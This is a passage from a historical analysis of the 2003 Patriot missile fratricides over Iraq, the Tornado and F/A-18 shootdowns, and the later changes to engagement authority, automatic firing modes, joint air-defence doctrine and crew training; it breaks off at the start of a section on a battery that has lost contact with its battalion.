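# Changes to Patriot Rules of Engagement, Operating Modes and Crew Training after 2003

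## How a Patriot battery decides to fire, and the two shootdowns of 2003

Patriot is a mobile ground-based missile system used against aircraft, cruise missiles and short-range ballistic missiles. The US Army has had it in service since 1984, and several allied forces also use it. During the invasion of Iraq in March and April 2003, US Patriot batteries shot down a Royal Air Force Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen. Such mistaken attacks on one's own side are called fratricide, or friendly fire. In the years that followed, the Army and the Air Force changed who may order a Patriot shot, to what extent the system may fire automatically, how it sorts and identifies radar detections, and how its crews train.

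The Army's inquiry reports remain classified, and the Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the US Secretary of Defense, published only a summary of its study. Public knowledge of what went wrong comes from such summaries, the Army's technical reports and the recollections of people involved.

### From radar track to launch

The battery, the basic fighting unit, consists of a radar, a van called the engagement control station, a power plant, a set of antenna masts and eight launchers, according to *Patriot Air Defense System*, a chapter of a pre-war Army handbook. Each launcher holds four older PAC-2 missiles, which explode close to the target, or sixteen newer PAC-3 missiles, which strike it directly. *Enhancing Training of Supervisory Control Skills for Automated Systems* (Drzymala, Graves and colleagues, 2019) describes a crew of three in the van: a tactical control officer,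 a tactical control assistant and a communications operator. The officer and the assistant run the radar and fire the missiles.

According to *FM-44-15-1*, the Army's 1987 Patriot manual, a battalion normally has six batteries and directs them from its own control post, the information and coordination central. A tactical director and an assistant sit there at two consoles, with a panel between them that displays the status of every battery. The director uses a voice circuit to the brigade to determine whose aircraft a track is, and the assistant uses a separate one for engagements.

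Army Patriot units fight under the operational control of the Air Force, whose controlling authority is at the top of the chain and grants permission to engage, according to *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017). John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory, has worked on Patriot and similar systems for more than 35 years, and much of what outsiders know about the crews comes from him. In 2003 an air operations centre in Saudi Arabia, under a US Air Force general, held tactical control of all air defence in the campaign, while the land commander in Kuwait kept operational command of the Army's batteries.

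When an object enters the radar's search area, the radar detects it and starts a track, a running record of its position and movement that operators see as a symbol on their screens. The track data go to a computer in the van, where software classifies the object, for example as an aircraft or a ballistic missile. Identification is the separate judgment of whether the track is friendly, hostile or unknown. The main electronic aid to identification is IFF (identification friend or foe), a radio query that a friendly aircraft's transponder answers. Coalition aircraft over Iraq used Mode 1, an unencrypted code, and Mode 4, an encrypted one. A crew can also identify a track by procedure, for instance because it is flying through an area set aside for friendly aircraft.

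In practice the two judgments rely partly on the same evidence. According to the British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), Patriot recognises hostile missiles by their flight profile and other characteristics, including the lack of an IFF reply. A failed transponder therefore removes evidence that a track is friendly and also adds to the evidence that it is a missile.

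The operators are supposed to supply what the computer lacks by comparing the track with information from the battalion and other sources, judging whether it is a valid target, and applying the rules of engagement. If they decide to fire, the computer sends a launch command to one of the launchers by fibre-optic cable or radio. The radar picks up the outgoing missile and opens a two-way data link with it, and the computer steers it close to the target. A PAC-2's seeker then locks onto the target while the radar illuminates it, and a proximity fuze sets off the warhead. A PAC-3 uses its own seeker to steer directly into the target. An operator can still abort the shot while the missile is in the air.

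### Semi-automatic and automatic

In semi-automatic engagement mode, Patriot fires only after an operator authorises the shot, while in automatic mode it fires at a qualifying target unless an operator stops it. The 1987 manual treats the engagement mode as separate from the choice between automatic and manual identification, so "automatic" alone does not fully describe how a crew has set up its system.

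*The Human Side of Automation* (Hawley, Mares and Giammanco, 2005) reproduces the engineer Thomas Sheridan's ten-step scale of automation, which runs from a computer that gives no help to one that ignores its operator. At step five the computer carries out its own suggestion if the person approves, and at step six the person has a limited time to veto it. Patriot's semi-automatic and automatic modes fit these two steps fairly well. If the crew is confused, distracted or slow, the battery will fire nothing in semi-automatic mode but will fire at whatever the software has selected in automatic mode.

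An engineer at Patriot's main contractor told Hawley that the automatic mode's control logic was adapted from Safeguard, an American anti-ballistic missile system of the 1970s designed to intercept a nuclear salvo at the edge of space. Patriot operates at lower altitudes, where the air is more cluttered and errors of classification and identification are more likely. Early studies in which Hawley took part found the logic too "brittle" for use against aircraft, meaning that it handled unusual or ambiguous cases badly. The mode also gave operators few chances to influence an engagement once it had started. The first units to receive Patriot were instructed not to use automatic mode, which the Army reserved for certain Cold War emergencies.

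That advice did not work for ballistic missiles. A tactical ballistic missile is a short-range rocket that falls on its target along an arc and leaves the defender between a few seconds and a few minutes to respond. From 1988 the Army upgraded Patriot to give it a limited ability to intercept these missiles, and crews used it against Iraqi Scuds in the Gulf War of 1991. The steps of an intercept are too many and too quick for a person to perform one by one, so the crews switched to automatic. Hawley and colleagues use Sheridan's term for this change of mode, saying that the operator is "trading" control to the computer.

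Hawley declines to judge how well Patriot performed against the Scuds, but he is certain that the Army came home confident in the system and came to rely on its automatic mode, despite anecdotal reports of near misses with friendly aircraft. An Army briefing on the lessons of 2003, revealed by Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems*, supports part of this account. According to the briefing, Patriot's tactical control officers had trained mainly for ballistic missiles for twelve years, and some of the skills they needed to track everything else in the air had weakened.

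Hawley had argued against the automatic mode in an unpublished 1992 paper, so he is not a neutral witness, and his account of the early guidance is a recollection from more than thirty years later. But the Defense Science Board reached a similar view of the outcome, finding that the operating protocol in 2003 was "largely automatic" and that operators had learned to trust the software. The Board also thought that a heavy missile attack would call for such a design, and Hawley agrees that a large salvo could overwhelm operators who had to approve every shot. Neither wanted the automatic mode removed, but both objected that the Army had used it in a war it did not suit.

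### The Tornado

Shortly before three in the morning on 23 March 2003, local time, Tornado ZG710, the second of a pair, was returning to Ali Al Salem Air Base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. (British documents give the date as 22 March, by Greenwich time.) A Patriot crew was watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles. As the Tornado began its descent, its flight profile matched the computer's criteria for an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes on a radar's emissions and so threatens the battery. The crew's screen showed the symbol for such a missile, heading straight at them. The battery sent an IFF query and received no answer. The crew fired, and the Patriot missile hit the aircraft at just under 18,000 feet, killing the pilot and navigator instantly.

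The rules then in force permitted the shot, because a battery could fire in self-defence against an anti-radiation missile without waiting for higher authority. US Central Command, which ran the war, concluded that the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense" and found no negligence, according to the American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). Nobody was charged or disciplined.

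Central Command blamed the misidentification on the aircraft's failed transponder. The RAF's board of inquiry, which had the Tornado's data recorder, the wreckage and witness statements from both countries, found several causes, and Caplin (2004), a British defence minister, told Parliament that no single one was to blame. The transponder had failed, most likely through a loss of power that gave the crew no warning in the cockpit. The criteria in Patriot's computer were also very broad, because they covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world. The board thought they should have been much tighter and based on what Iraq was known to have. The battery's communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, so it could reach its battalion only through a radio relay with a neighbouring battery. It had also not loaded the Mode 1 codes, which the board counted as a contributory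 factor. That finding is open to some doubt, since a transponder without power presumably would not have answered a Mode 1 query either.

McCarthy's MIT thesis, *A System Theoretic Safety Analysis of Friendly Fire Prevention* (2013), traces the battery's part in the shootdown to two failures. The system classified the aircraft as a missile, and nothing identified it as friendly. By the end, the battery depended on Mode 4 alone for identification, and Mode 4 failed. A full air picture from the battalion might have corrected the software's error, and a narrower definition of an anti-radiation missile might have prevented it even with a failed transponder.

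The accounts disagree about how long the crew had. The Ministry of Defence puts it at about one minute. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007), a study of how the Army handled the human side of the system, gives less than ten seconds. The ministry's figure deserves more weight because it comes from the inquiry into this event, whereas Hawley mentions his in passing while discussing ballistic missiles. The figures may also measure different intervals, such as the whole time the track appeared threatening and the last part of that time, when the crew could still decide. On either figure, a short delay would have mattered, because the board judged that the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

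It is also unclear how much of the decision to fire was the crew's. The ministry writes that the crew launched the missile but does not mention the engagement mode. Hawley attributes both 2003 shootdowns to the decision to rely on automatic mode. A crew that has only seconds to decide and has been told for years to trust the computer may approve its proposed shots almost as readily as it would let them go ahead in automatic mode.

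On 2 April a Patriot missile destroyed the Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot after the system reported a ballistic missile that did not exist.

### Eleven engagements, 41,000 sorties

Patriot's task in that war was defence against ballistic missiles. According to the Defense Science Board, it had no assigned role against aircraft, and its only other authority was to defend itself against anti-radiation missiles. Both friendly aircraft were shot down because they were misclassified as missiles, so the lack of an assigned role against aircraft did not protect them.

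The Board judged the system a substantial success against real missiles. Patriot units engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they protected. Data from other sensors supported counting eight of the intercepts as successes, and the Board rated the ninth a probable success. Hawley counts 11 engagements by US units, nine of ballistic missiles and two (18%) of friendly aircraft. Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air defence centre at Fort Bliss in Texas, considered that rate unacceptable and asked the Army Research Laboratory to find out how it had happened.

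The two losses were rare relative to the number of friendly flights. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in the 30 days of the campaign, or roughly 20,000 for each aircraft lost, among some 60 Patriot fire units (up to 40 American and 22 from four other countries). The Board estimated that Patriot's possible observations of friendly aircraft ran into the millions. On the crude assumption that every unit observed every sortie once, the total would be about 2.5 million. With that many observations, a system that made a fatal error less than once in a million could still have shot down two aircraft.

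The risk per flight, which matters most to a pilot, was small. The 18% figure is more useful to a crew judging how far to trust a target on the screen, but it depends heavily on how many missiles the enemy fires. If Patriot had engaged ninety ballistic missiles and made the same two errors, the figure would have been about 2%. The Board put the ratio of friendly sorties to enemy missiles at 4,000 to 1. With so few real targets, even rare errors make up a large share of the targets the system displays, so the case for a human check is strong. In a mass attack, those errors matter less than the missiles a slow crew would let through.

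The weaknesses were known before the war. The Board found that Mode 4 performed very poorly in Iraq, as it had in many training exercises, and said it was puzzled that nobody had found the resolve to fix it. One reason for the failures in earlier exercises and tests, according to the Army's lessons briefing, was that aircraft transponders jammed when they received too many queries. A series of operational tests had also shown that Patriot's software could mistake one kind of target for another. According to Hawley, the Army assumed that operators would make up for this, never tested whether they could, and did not cover the problem in their training.

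The services could change four things without building a new weapon. They could move the authority to fire and end the battery's right to shoot in self-defence on its own judgment. They could restrict the automatic mode so that a launch required a person's consent. Engineers could tighten the classification software and repair the identification equipment so that fewer friendly aircraft appeared on the screen as missiles. And the Army could retrain its crews, who had practised against generic threats but had little practice in recognising false alarms.

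## Emergency restrictions during the invasion, March and April 2003

On 24 March, the day after the Tornado was lost, the radar of a Patriot battery about 30 miles south of Najaf locked onto an American F-16, and the pilot fired a radar-homing missile that damaged the radar. According to the Associated Press' *F-16 Fires on Patriot Missile Battery* (2003), Central Command was investigating the incident "to identify procedural changes" that would protect both aircrews and Patriot crews. Its spokesman did not elaborate and denied that two incidents in two days indicated a failure of Patriot.

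According to Government Executive, the crew had left the battery running automatically while they took cover, and the radar misidentified the F-16 as an enemy. StrategyPage's *Air Defense* (2003), dated 1 April, reported that crews were on the alert for the same flaw. The next day, two Patriot missiles destroyed the Navy F/A-18.

### Launchers in standby

Commanders told crews to be alert. After the Tornado loss, according to Hawley, they also had fire units lower their launchers from ready to standby. A launcher in standby does not fire, so someone had to return at least one to ready before the system could engage a target. The rest of the battery worked as before, and the engagement mode stayed automatic.

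Hawley writes that commanders "apparently" wanted a "second look" at each target, so the order's purpose is partly his inference. He does not say who gave the order, when they gave it or whether it covered every battery in the theatre.

Semi-automatic mode would also have provided a second look. Hawley does not explain why commanders did not choose it, but speed is the likely reason. Arms Control Association's *Army Report Details Patriot Record in Iraq War* summarises a history of the campaign by the 32nd Army Air and Missile Defense Command, which was responsible for protecting US ground forces from air and missile attack. Crews had only about 90 seconds to detect and engage Iraq's FROG-7 rockets because the rockets' flight times were so short. With automatic mode still on, a crew only had to raise a launcher and the computer would carry out the rest of the engagement.

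The arrangement may have worked for a few days. Central Command had counted eight Iraqi missiles destroyed by 27 March, according to the Arms Control Association, and some of those intercepts may have taken place after the launchers went to standby. If so, they would not have revealed that an order to get ready also fired the weapon, because crews wanted to fire when the track was a real missile.

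### The second of April

Lieutenant Nathan White was flying one of two F/A-18s near Karbala, returning to the carrier Kitty Hawk. The Patriot batteries below were protecting the Army's 3rd Infantry Division as it drove north towards Baghdad. White had written in his last e-mail home that avoiding Patriots was one of his main concerns (UPI, 2003).

Central Command released a summary of its investigation in December 2004. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) reports that one battery mistook White's aircraft for an Iraqi missile and notified the battalion's information and coordination central, where the staff designated its path as a missile track. Seconds later, a second battery, closer to the front, also detected a missile and decided that the missile was heading for it and the troops it was defending. The matching reports made the operators at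 all three posts "increasingly confident" that the threat was real.

According to Hawley, the tactical director at the battalion ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready," because he wanted to prepare for a shot. But the batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, which he either did not know or forgot under pressure. Once a launcher was ready, the system engaged the track without further orders. White radioed that he had seen two launches, and he tried to evade the missiles. His father, who had spoken to Navy officials, said the missiles destroyed the aircraft in less than ten seconds.

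The published accounts differ over what the director ordered. In the Washington Post's paraphrase, the command centre ordered the launch of two missiles. *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*, an unofficial copy of an NBC report on NBC News Clone, quotes the summary's wording that the centre "ordered the targeted battery to launch status", after which two missiles were launched. This fits Hawley's version, in which the order concerned the launchers and the shots followed from it. The investigators also found that soldiers had violated the procedures for obtaining launch status, but the summary does not identify the procedures or the violation.

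Central Command and Hawley disagree more deeply about what the radars had detected. Central Command said that two batteries mistook a real aircraft for a missile. Hawley says the track was false, and that electromagnetic interference made a ballistic missile appear on the screen when nothing was there. In this account, the PAC-3 missile flew to where its target should have been, switched to its own seeker, and found White's aircraft. Hawley does not believe the crew knew for certain that they had hit an F/A-18.

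His version explains how trained operators could confuse an aircraft with a much faster missile, which the official summary does not. The 32nd Command's history gives his version some support. So much electronic equipment was running on the battlefield that signals interfered with one another and confused radars and radios. The command thought this could have contributed to the loss of the American fighter, but did not claim to have proved it.

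In either version of events, the operators gave the second battery's report too much weight, because two Patriot radars close together and running similar software could suffer the same interference or make the same classification error. Confirmation from a different kind of sensor would have been stronger evidence.

The crews may also have lacked warnings about problems at other Patriot sites. The U.S. Army's *Operation Iraqi Freedom* (2003), an internal information paper, records that Patriot sites in the theatre had experienced "anomalies" but that units in Saudi Arabia, Kuwait and Jordan had not shared information about them.

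### How an order to prepare became an order to fire

The system launches automatically only if there is a track, the track qualifies as a target, and a launcher is available. Standby made the launchers unavailable but did not affect the other two conditions. The software had already selected the false missile as a target when the director ordered the launchers off standby, so his order removed the only thing preventing a launch.

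The safeguard therefore required an officer to decide only whether to raise the launchers, not whether to approve a target. A careful officer facing a possible missile has good reason to raise them before he has made up his mind about the track. In semi-automatic mode, he could have done so, continued examining the track, and then authorised or refused the shot. With the batteries in automatic, raising the launchers would cause a launch, so he had to finish examining the track first.

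The division of work between the battalion and its batteries made the mistake easier. The director gave the order at one post, but its effect depended on a setting at another. "Ready" normally describes a state of preparation, so the word would not have reminded him that the batteries were in automatic. According to the Army's information paper, soldiers had little general knowledge of the data loaded into Patriot at start-up or of how those data affected the fight. The paper does not mention this engagement, but soldiers with so little knowledge were poorly prepared to work out how a new launcher rule would interact with an old engagement mode.

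The Army could have reduced the danger by training everyone to treat "ready" as a firing order, but that would have defeated much of the purpose of the second look. The Army later replaced the arrangement with Weapon Safe, a control that requires explicit consent before the system engages a track.

### The recommended reprimand

An Army board of inquiry later recommended that a general officer formally reprimand the tactical director. According to Hawley, the board faulted him for not terminating the engagement after the missiles had launched, and believed he had enough evidence at the time to do so.

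Hawley thought the reprimand was unwarranted and called the board's reasoning an obvious case of hindsight bias, the tendency to think that an outcome was easier to foresee than it was. He argued that the crews in both shootdowns did what the Army had trained them to do and what their commanders had encouraged.

The timing strengthens his objection. If the missiles took less than ten seconds to reach the aircraft, as White's father said, the director had only that time to notice a launch he had not intended, start to doubt a track that two batteries had reported, and get an abort order to the crew. An abort was technically possible, but the board expected him to take only seconds to reverse a judgment that all the information reaching him seemed to confirm.

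The case against the order itself is stronger, because Central Command found that the way the battery reached launch status violated procedure. But much of the fault still lies with whoever devised a precaution that a routine-sounding instruction could cancel.

Hawley does not say whether the director ever received the reprimand. A Central Command spokeswoman told the Washington Post in December 2004 that "no disciplinary action was warranted" and that there were no plans to punish anyone. Both accounts could be true if a senior officer rejected the board's recommendation. General John Abizaid, who headed Central Command, had asked for a review of the findings, which helps to explain why the summary took more than 20 months to appear. The spokeswoman did not know how the review had ended. White's father did not want anyone punished.

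### The Air Force withdraws permission to fire

Hawley writes that after the second shootdown, the Air Force denied Patriot units any authority to engage, even in self-defence. A battery could fire only when the Air Force controlling authority specifically approved the shot. This was much stricter than standby, and it removed the self-defence exception that had permitted the Tornado engagement.

Hawley, the source for this order, gives neither its date nor its text. The order does not seem to have been widely known at the time. In the Los Angeles Times' *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a ‘Friendly Fire’ Failing*, published on 21 April 2003, the missile-defence critic Joseph Cirincione complained that the military should have stood Patriot down until it understood the shootings. Philip Coyle, a former head of Pentagon weapons testing, said that a system unable to tell an aircraft from a missile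 needed much more restrictive rules of engagement. If Hawley is right, the Air Force had already imposed rules that were almost as restrictive as possible.

The order did almost nothing to weaken Patriot's defense against enemy aircraft, because no Iraqi aircraft flew during the war. Hawley judged that it took Patriot "out of the fight" against ballistic missiles, because there would often be too little time to obtain approval. Crews had 90 seconds to detect a FROG-7, decide whether to engage it and launch. Under the new rule, they also had to send a request up the chain of command and receive an answer within that time.

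The communications of 2003 were poorly suited to requests for permission. The Third Infantry Division recorded in its after-action report that it received no digital warning of ballistic missiles at any point in the battle. Its data link worked well and regularly carried tracks of more than 100 aircraft at once, but the missiles' flights ended before the warning system could identify a launch and distribute the data. The division's only warnings came from listening to an Air Force satellite radio network. A request for permission would also have needed time for someone to consider it and send a reply.

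According to the Army's information paper, Patriot would probably be the only system to detect a short-range ballistic missile, yet the Army had put no emphasis on connecting Patriot units in Kuwait to the joint data network. An Air Force officer could check a supposed aircraft against flight plans and other radars, but for a supposed missile he might have had only the battery's own report. His review could then have added delay without much new information.

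To address the same shortage of time, the 32nd Command recommended that the Army consider putting more senior officers in charge of Patriot batteries, so that whoever had to decide in 90 seconds would decide well. This would have kept the decision near the radar, whereas the Air Force moved it away.

Nobody found out how the Air Force's rule would have performed in an attack. Patriot units fired no more missiles during the invasion and, Hawley writes, "luckily" had no more ballistic missiles to shoot at. Most of the threat had already passed. Eight of the nine missiles in the Army's final count of intercepts had been shot down by 27 March, if Central Command counted intercepts the same way. Iraq fired at least 23 ballistic and cruise missiles, and Patriot did not engage nine of them. The 32nd Command gave no official reason, although it implied that at least three were on harmless courses.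 Without the dates of those nine missiles, it is impossible to rule out that one arrived after the order.

In hindsight, the order was probably worth the risk. If coalition aircraft flew their 41,000 sorties at an even rate over the 30 days of the campaign, more than half took off after 2 April. At the rate of loss up to that date, Patriot would have shot down about two more coalition aircraft. This estimate is weak because it rests on only two events, and commanders in early April could not know that Iraq's missile fire was almost over. If Iraq had saved a salvo for the defence of Baghdad, the order could have left thousands of soldiers without protection.

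### Automatic mode and the instructions to pilots

Some histories describe the wartime measures differently. The journalist David Axe writes in *Fact* (The National Interest, 2021, first published in March 2020) that commanders barred Patriot crews from placing their launchers in fully automatic modes. He repeats this in a later version of the article, *In 2003, a U.S. Air Force F-16 and a U.S. Army Missile* (Trench Art). Both versions draw heavily on *The Unseen War*, Benjamin Lambeth's history of the air campaign, which is probably the source of the claim. Axe credits Lambeth by name for many other sentences, but not for this one.

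Hawley, by contrast, says the batteries were in automatic mode with their launchers in standby. Much of the conflict comes from comparing different periods. Hawley's description covers the time between the two shootdowns, from 23 March to 2 April. Axe places the ban after the F/A-18 loss, and for that period Hawley describes the withdrawal of authority but does not mention the engagement mode. The two accounts could both be right. An order from the Air Force would not by itself have stopped a battery in automatic mode with a ready launcher, so commanders needed some way to enforce it, and a ban on that mode would have done so. Alternatively, Axe's phrase about "launchers" on automatic may be a garbled description of the standby rule.

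Hawley's version is better supported for the days before 2 April. The Defense Science Board described the operating protocol as largely automatic, and Central Command's wording about "launch status" fits a system in which only the launchers still had to be readied. In July 2003, Government Executive reported that an Army lessons briefing recommended operating the systems manually rather than automatically. That recommendation came after the war and does not establish whether crews had already switched to manual operation in April.

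Axe also reports that after 2 April pilots were told to use the unencrypted form of IFF, which was more reliable than the encrypted Mode 4. An enemy can copy an unencrypted code more easily, but that mattered little because no Iraqi aircraft were flying. Before this instruction, aircrews had partly improvised. Axe quotes Lambeth as saying that pilots whom a Patriot radar had locked onto dropped chaff (strips that confuse radar), manoeuvred hard, and called the airborne control aircraft to have the battery break its lock.

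The instruction addressed the kind of error that had killed the Tornado's crew. Armada International's *Who Goes There* (2017) reports that the RAF's board of inquiry concluded that a Mode 4 reply would have prevented that engagement. A second code gave a friendly aircraft another chance to be recognised, but it would not have saved the Tornado, whose transponder had failed. If Hawley is right about the false track, it probably would not have saved White either, because the battery was not aiming at an aircraft that could have answered.

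## Who may order a shot: engagement authority since 2003

Joint doctrine, the guidance that all the American services share, allowed the Air Force to take away Patriot's permission to fire in April 2003. Under the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Doctrine for Countering Air and Missile Threats* (1999), the commander of a war normally appoints an area air defence commander, who sets the firing procedures for every surface-to-air missile unit in the theatre, whichever service owns it. In 2003 an Air Force general had that authority over the Army's batteries.

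The Joint Chiefs reissued this doctrine in 2007, 2012, 2017 and 2023. These editions are the best public evidence of how the services divided authority after the war. They are weaker evidence of what a crew was allowed to do on a given day, because commanders may depart from doctrine in exceptional circumstances and they classify their wartime rules.

### Identify, commit, engage

The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Countering Air and Missile Threats* (2017) describes three separate authorities that must be exercised before a battery fires at an aircraft. Identification authority is the right to label an unknown contact, for example as friendly or hostile. Commit authority is the right to assign a unit to a contact and have it prepare, for instance by ordering a Patriot battery to track and target the contact. Engagement authority is the right to permit the shot. The commander of the whole force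 holds engagement authority first and normally passes it to the area air defence commander, who may pass it on to the commander of a region or sector.

According to the 2017 edition, commit authority does not imply engagement authority, and the decision to fire remains separate even when one unit holds both. That distinction broke down over Karbala on 2 April 2003, when the tactical director ordered the launchers to ready. In these terms, he meant only to commit his batteries, but his order also engaged the target. The rule governs what people may do and does not change the settings on a console.

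Identification can be positive or procedural. Positive identification relies on evidence such as an IFF reply, a sighting, or a radar contact that matches an authenticated voice report. In procedural identification, a crew assumes an aircraft is friendly if it keeps to published routes, heights and times. If the aircraft breaks those rules and nobody has positively identified it, the crew may assume it is hostile. The Joint Chiefs accept that relying on procedural identification raises the risk of friendly fire. They also name Patriot among the systems that can identify tracks automatically. Automatic identification saves time but can lead to an attack on a friendly aircraft or protect an enemy one.

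The Tornado should have passed the procedural test because, as McCarthy relates, the RAF's board of inquiry found that it had followed the established speeds and heights for its approach to Ali Al Salem. The board also suspected that the approach procedures would have routed the aircraft differently if the people who wrote them had considered where the Patriot batteries were. Following the procedures therefore took the aircraft towards a battery whose software classified its descent as an attack.

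### Free, tight and hold

The area air defence commander tells missile units how much proof they need by declaring a weapons control status for a particular area and time. The Joint Chiefs of Staff defined the three statuses in 1999, and the 2017 edition still uses them:

- Under "weapons free", a unit may fire at any target that it has not positively recognised as friendly.
- Under "weapons tight", it may fire only at targets that it has recognised as hostile.
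- Under "weapons hold", it may fire only in self-defence or in response to a formal order.

Crews may fire at an unidentified aircraft under "weapons free" but not under "weapons tight". Fire control orders allow quick changes. "Engage" directs or authorises fire at a particular target, and "cease engagement" stops the firing sequence against it. "Hold fire" is an emergency order to stop firing and, if technically possible, to keep missiles already in flight from reaching their targets.

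Even the strictest weapons control status, "weapons hold", would not have protected the Tornado. Patriot had no assigned role against aircraft in 2003, so the batteries were in practice close to that status for manned aircraft. But "hold" still allows a unit to fire in self-defence, and the crew believed it was doing so. The RAF's board concluded that the rules for engaging anti-radiation missiles were not robust enough to prevent such a mistake.

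The status determines what a battery may shoot at, while the method of control determines whether it has to ask first. Under centralised control, the battery requests permission for every track and holds its fire until higher headquarters grants it. Under decentralised control, it fires on its own judgment within the rules, and headquarters watches and intervenes only when it has to, for example to protect a friendly aircraft or to stop two batteries firing at the same target. Patriot's semi-automatic and automatic modes differ in the same way, but within the battery. Autonomous operation is for a battery that has lost all contact with its headquarters.

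According to the 2017 edition, decentralised control is the normal method for air defence in general, but commanders normally use centralised control to engage aircraft.

### A separate rule for ballistic missiles

Higher headquarters can keep authority over aircraft engagements because there is usually time to ask permission and a benefit in doing so. A short-range ballistic missile leaves little time, and often only the battery's own radar has detected it. Crews had 90 seconds against Iraq's FROG-7 rockets, so a 30-second request for permission would have used up a third of that time.

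Doctrine treated ballistic missiles separately both before and after the war, but the stated reason changed. In 1999 the Joint Chiefs of Staff wrote that the rules should allow immediate engagement because a ballistic missile has "a distinct flight profile". They assumed that nobody would confuse it with anything else. This proved wrong when crews fired at a ballistic missile that did not exist and shot down an F/A-18. In 2017 the Joint Chiefs gave the short time available as the reason for delegating authority to "the lowest practical level".

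The new reason is sounder, but the rule still depends on how the software labels a track. Firing at a track labelled as an aircraft normally requires approval from a sector commander or someone more senior. If the same track is labelled as a ballistic missile, a crew in a van may decide whether to fire. So a classification error also changes who has the authority to correct it. The crew that shot down the F/A-18 would have had at least as much freedom to fire under the published 2017 doctrine as under the 1999 doctrine.

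Hawley argues that an automated system run by inadequately trained operators is in effect fully automated. If he is right, giving such operators engagement authority in practice gives it to the software, and only better target classification or better training can prevent a repeat of the F/A-18 shootdown.

### What the new editions changed

The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Countering Air and Missile Threats* (2007), the first edition after the war, is 189 pages long, three times the length of the 1999 edition. Its summary of changes lists a significant new discussion of identification, commitment and engagement authorities, definitions of the regional and sector air defence commanders, and an appendix on combat identification. It also describes a deputy area air defence commander, a post that the head of an Army air and missile defence command may hold, which gave the Army a recognised place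 close to the officer who controls its batteries.

The summary mentions neither Patriot nor Iraq, so it does not establish that these additions were a response to the shootdowns. The same revision incorporated material from draft manuals on offensive and defensive operations, and some of the new text may have older origins. Identification and engagement were already separated in the Army's 1987 Patriot manual, in which the battalion's director and his assistant used different voice circuits for the two.

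The services also negotiate the wording of joint doctrine. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Airpower Gains in the Doctrine Wars*, the 1999 edition took seven years, and the services removed words and phrases that one of them associated too closely with another. A passage therefore shows what the services agreed to publish, and practice in the field may have changed earlier or differently.

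Hawley wrote in January 2017 that restrictions like those of April 2003 were still in place and that the Air Force retained engagement authority for any Patriot shot. The Joint Chiefs published their new edition three months later, and it only partly matches his account.

| Target | 1999 doctrine | 2017 doctrine | Hawley, 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | Area air defence commander sets the status and procedures | Normally a sector commander or higher | Air Force |
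| Ballistic missile | Rules should allow immediate engagement | The missile battery | Air Force |
| Cruise missile or drone | Same procedures as for aircraft | The lowest-level short-range unit; no example for Patriot | Air Force |
| Direct attack on the battery | Right of self-defence | Right of self-defence | Air Force |

Doctrine supports Hawley on aircraft, provided that an Air Force officer commands the sector, but contradicts him on ballistic missiles. The levels in the 2017 edition are examples, and a theatre commander can impose stricter ones, so Hawley may have known of an order that has not been made public. He may also have meant that the Air Force holds the authority and delegates it to the batteries in advance. This would fit the 2017 edition, under which planners are to establish conditions for "automatic permissions". No public document settles the matter, but the second explanation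 is more likely, because individual approval of each shot would defeat Patriot's main purpose, and Hawley himself considers the time too short for it.

The sources also conflict on self-defence. The 1999 and 2017 editions contain the same sentence, that the right of self-defence is inherent in all rules of engagement and weapons control procedures, and in 2017 the Joint Chiefs added that unit commanders "always retain" it. Yet Hawley reports that the Air Force denied Patriot units the right to fire even in self-defence. Both could be true if the Air Force left the right in place but raised the standard of proof. Self-defence requires a hostile act or demonstrated hostile intent, and a commander could rule that a symbol on a Patriot screen demonstrates neither. Hawley does not describe the order this way, though.

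It is also unclear how far the right of self-defence extends. The 2017 edition says it covers other American forces in the vicinity, but a U.S. Air Force doctrine publication says it "may or may not extend to defense of others" and that special instructions normally settle the question. For a battery guarding an infantry division, those instructions would decide whether a missile aimed at the infantry counts as an attack on the battery.

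People outside the services do not know whether authority over Patriot has moved since 2017, because the public record stops at about that point. Units receive special instructions with the orders for each air campaign, and outsiders rarely see them. A newer edition of the joint doctrine appeared on 6 April 2023, but its full text does not seem to be publicly available. The U.S. Air Force's *Summary of Key Changes for AFDP 3-01, Counterair Operations* lists some of the changes the Air Force took from it, such as replacing "attaining" with "achieving" in the definition of combat identification. Also in April 2023, the services issued ALSSA's *Multi-Service Tactics, Techniques, and Procedures for Air and Missile Defense* (2023), the working manual for these operations, which has appendices on a classified network.

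### The Army officer beside the Air Force controller

An Air Force controller who must approve a Patriot shot needs to know what the battery has seen and have a way to reply. The Army therefore provides an air defence fire control officer, who works with the controller and links him to the Patriot units. The officer can explain what a Patriot track is based on and pass on permission to fire or an order to hold fire.

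In 2007 the Joint Chiefs of Staff revised joint doctrine to discuss the "necessity and utility" of having a fire control officer, or a small team, at the headquarters of an area, regional or sector commander. The wording suggests that the post already existed and that the Joint Chiefs were now arguing for filling it. The revision strengthened the post in doctrine, but it is not evidence that the Army created the post after 2003. Hawley writes that the Army modified Patriot's chain of command and control to add oversight of engagement decisions. He does not name the posts involved, so the change may or may not have included the fire control officer.

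On 2 April 2003, such an officer could have asked whether any other kind of sensor had detected a missile but, with only seconds available, might still have asked too late.

The officer's usefulness also depends on communications. The Defense Science Board found that a Patriot battery in Iraq could be "very much alone", with its battalion as its closest connection and even that link sometimes weak. Formal authority can have gaps too. According to Air University's *No Base Is Safe*, joint doctrine gives little detail about execution. The article argues that without deliberate planning, Army air defences may not come under the same authority as the Air Force units they are supposed to defend.

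### A battery that has lost its battalion

Suppose that a battery's link to its battalion fails and that a track nobody has identified turns towards it.

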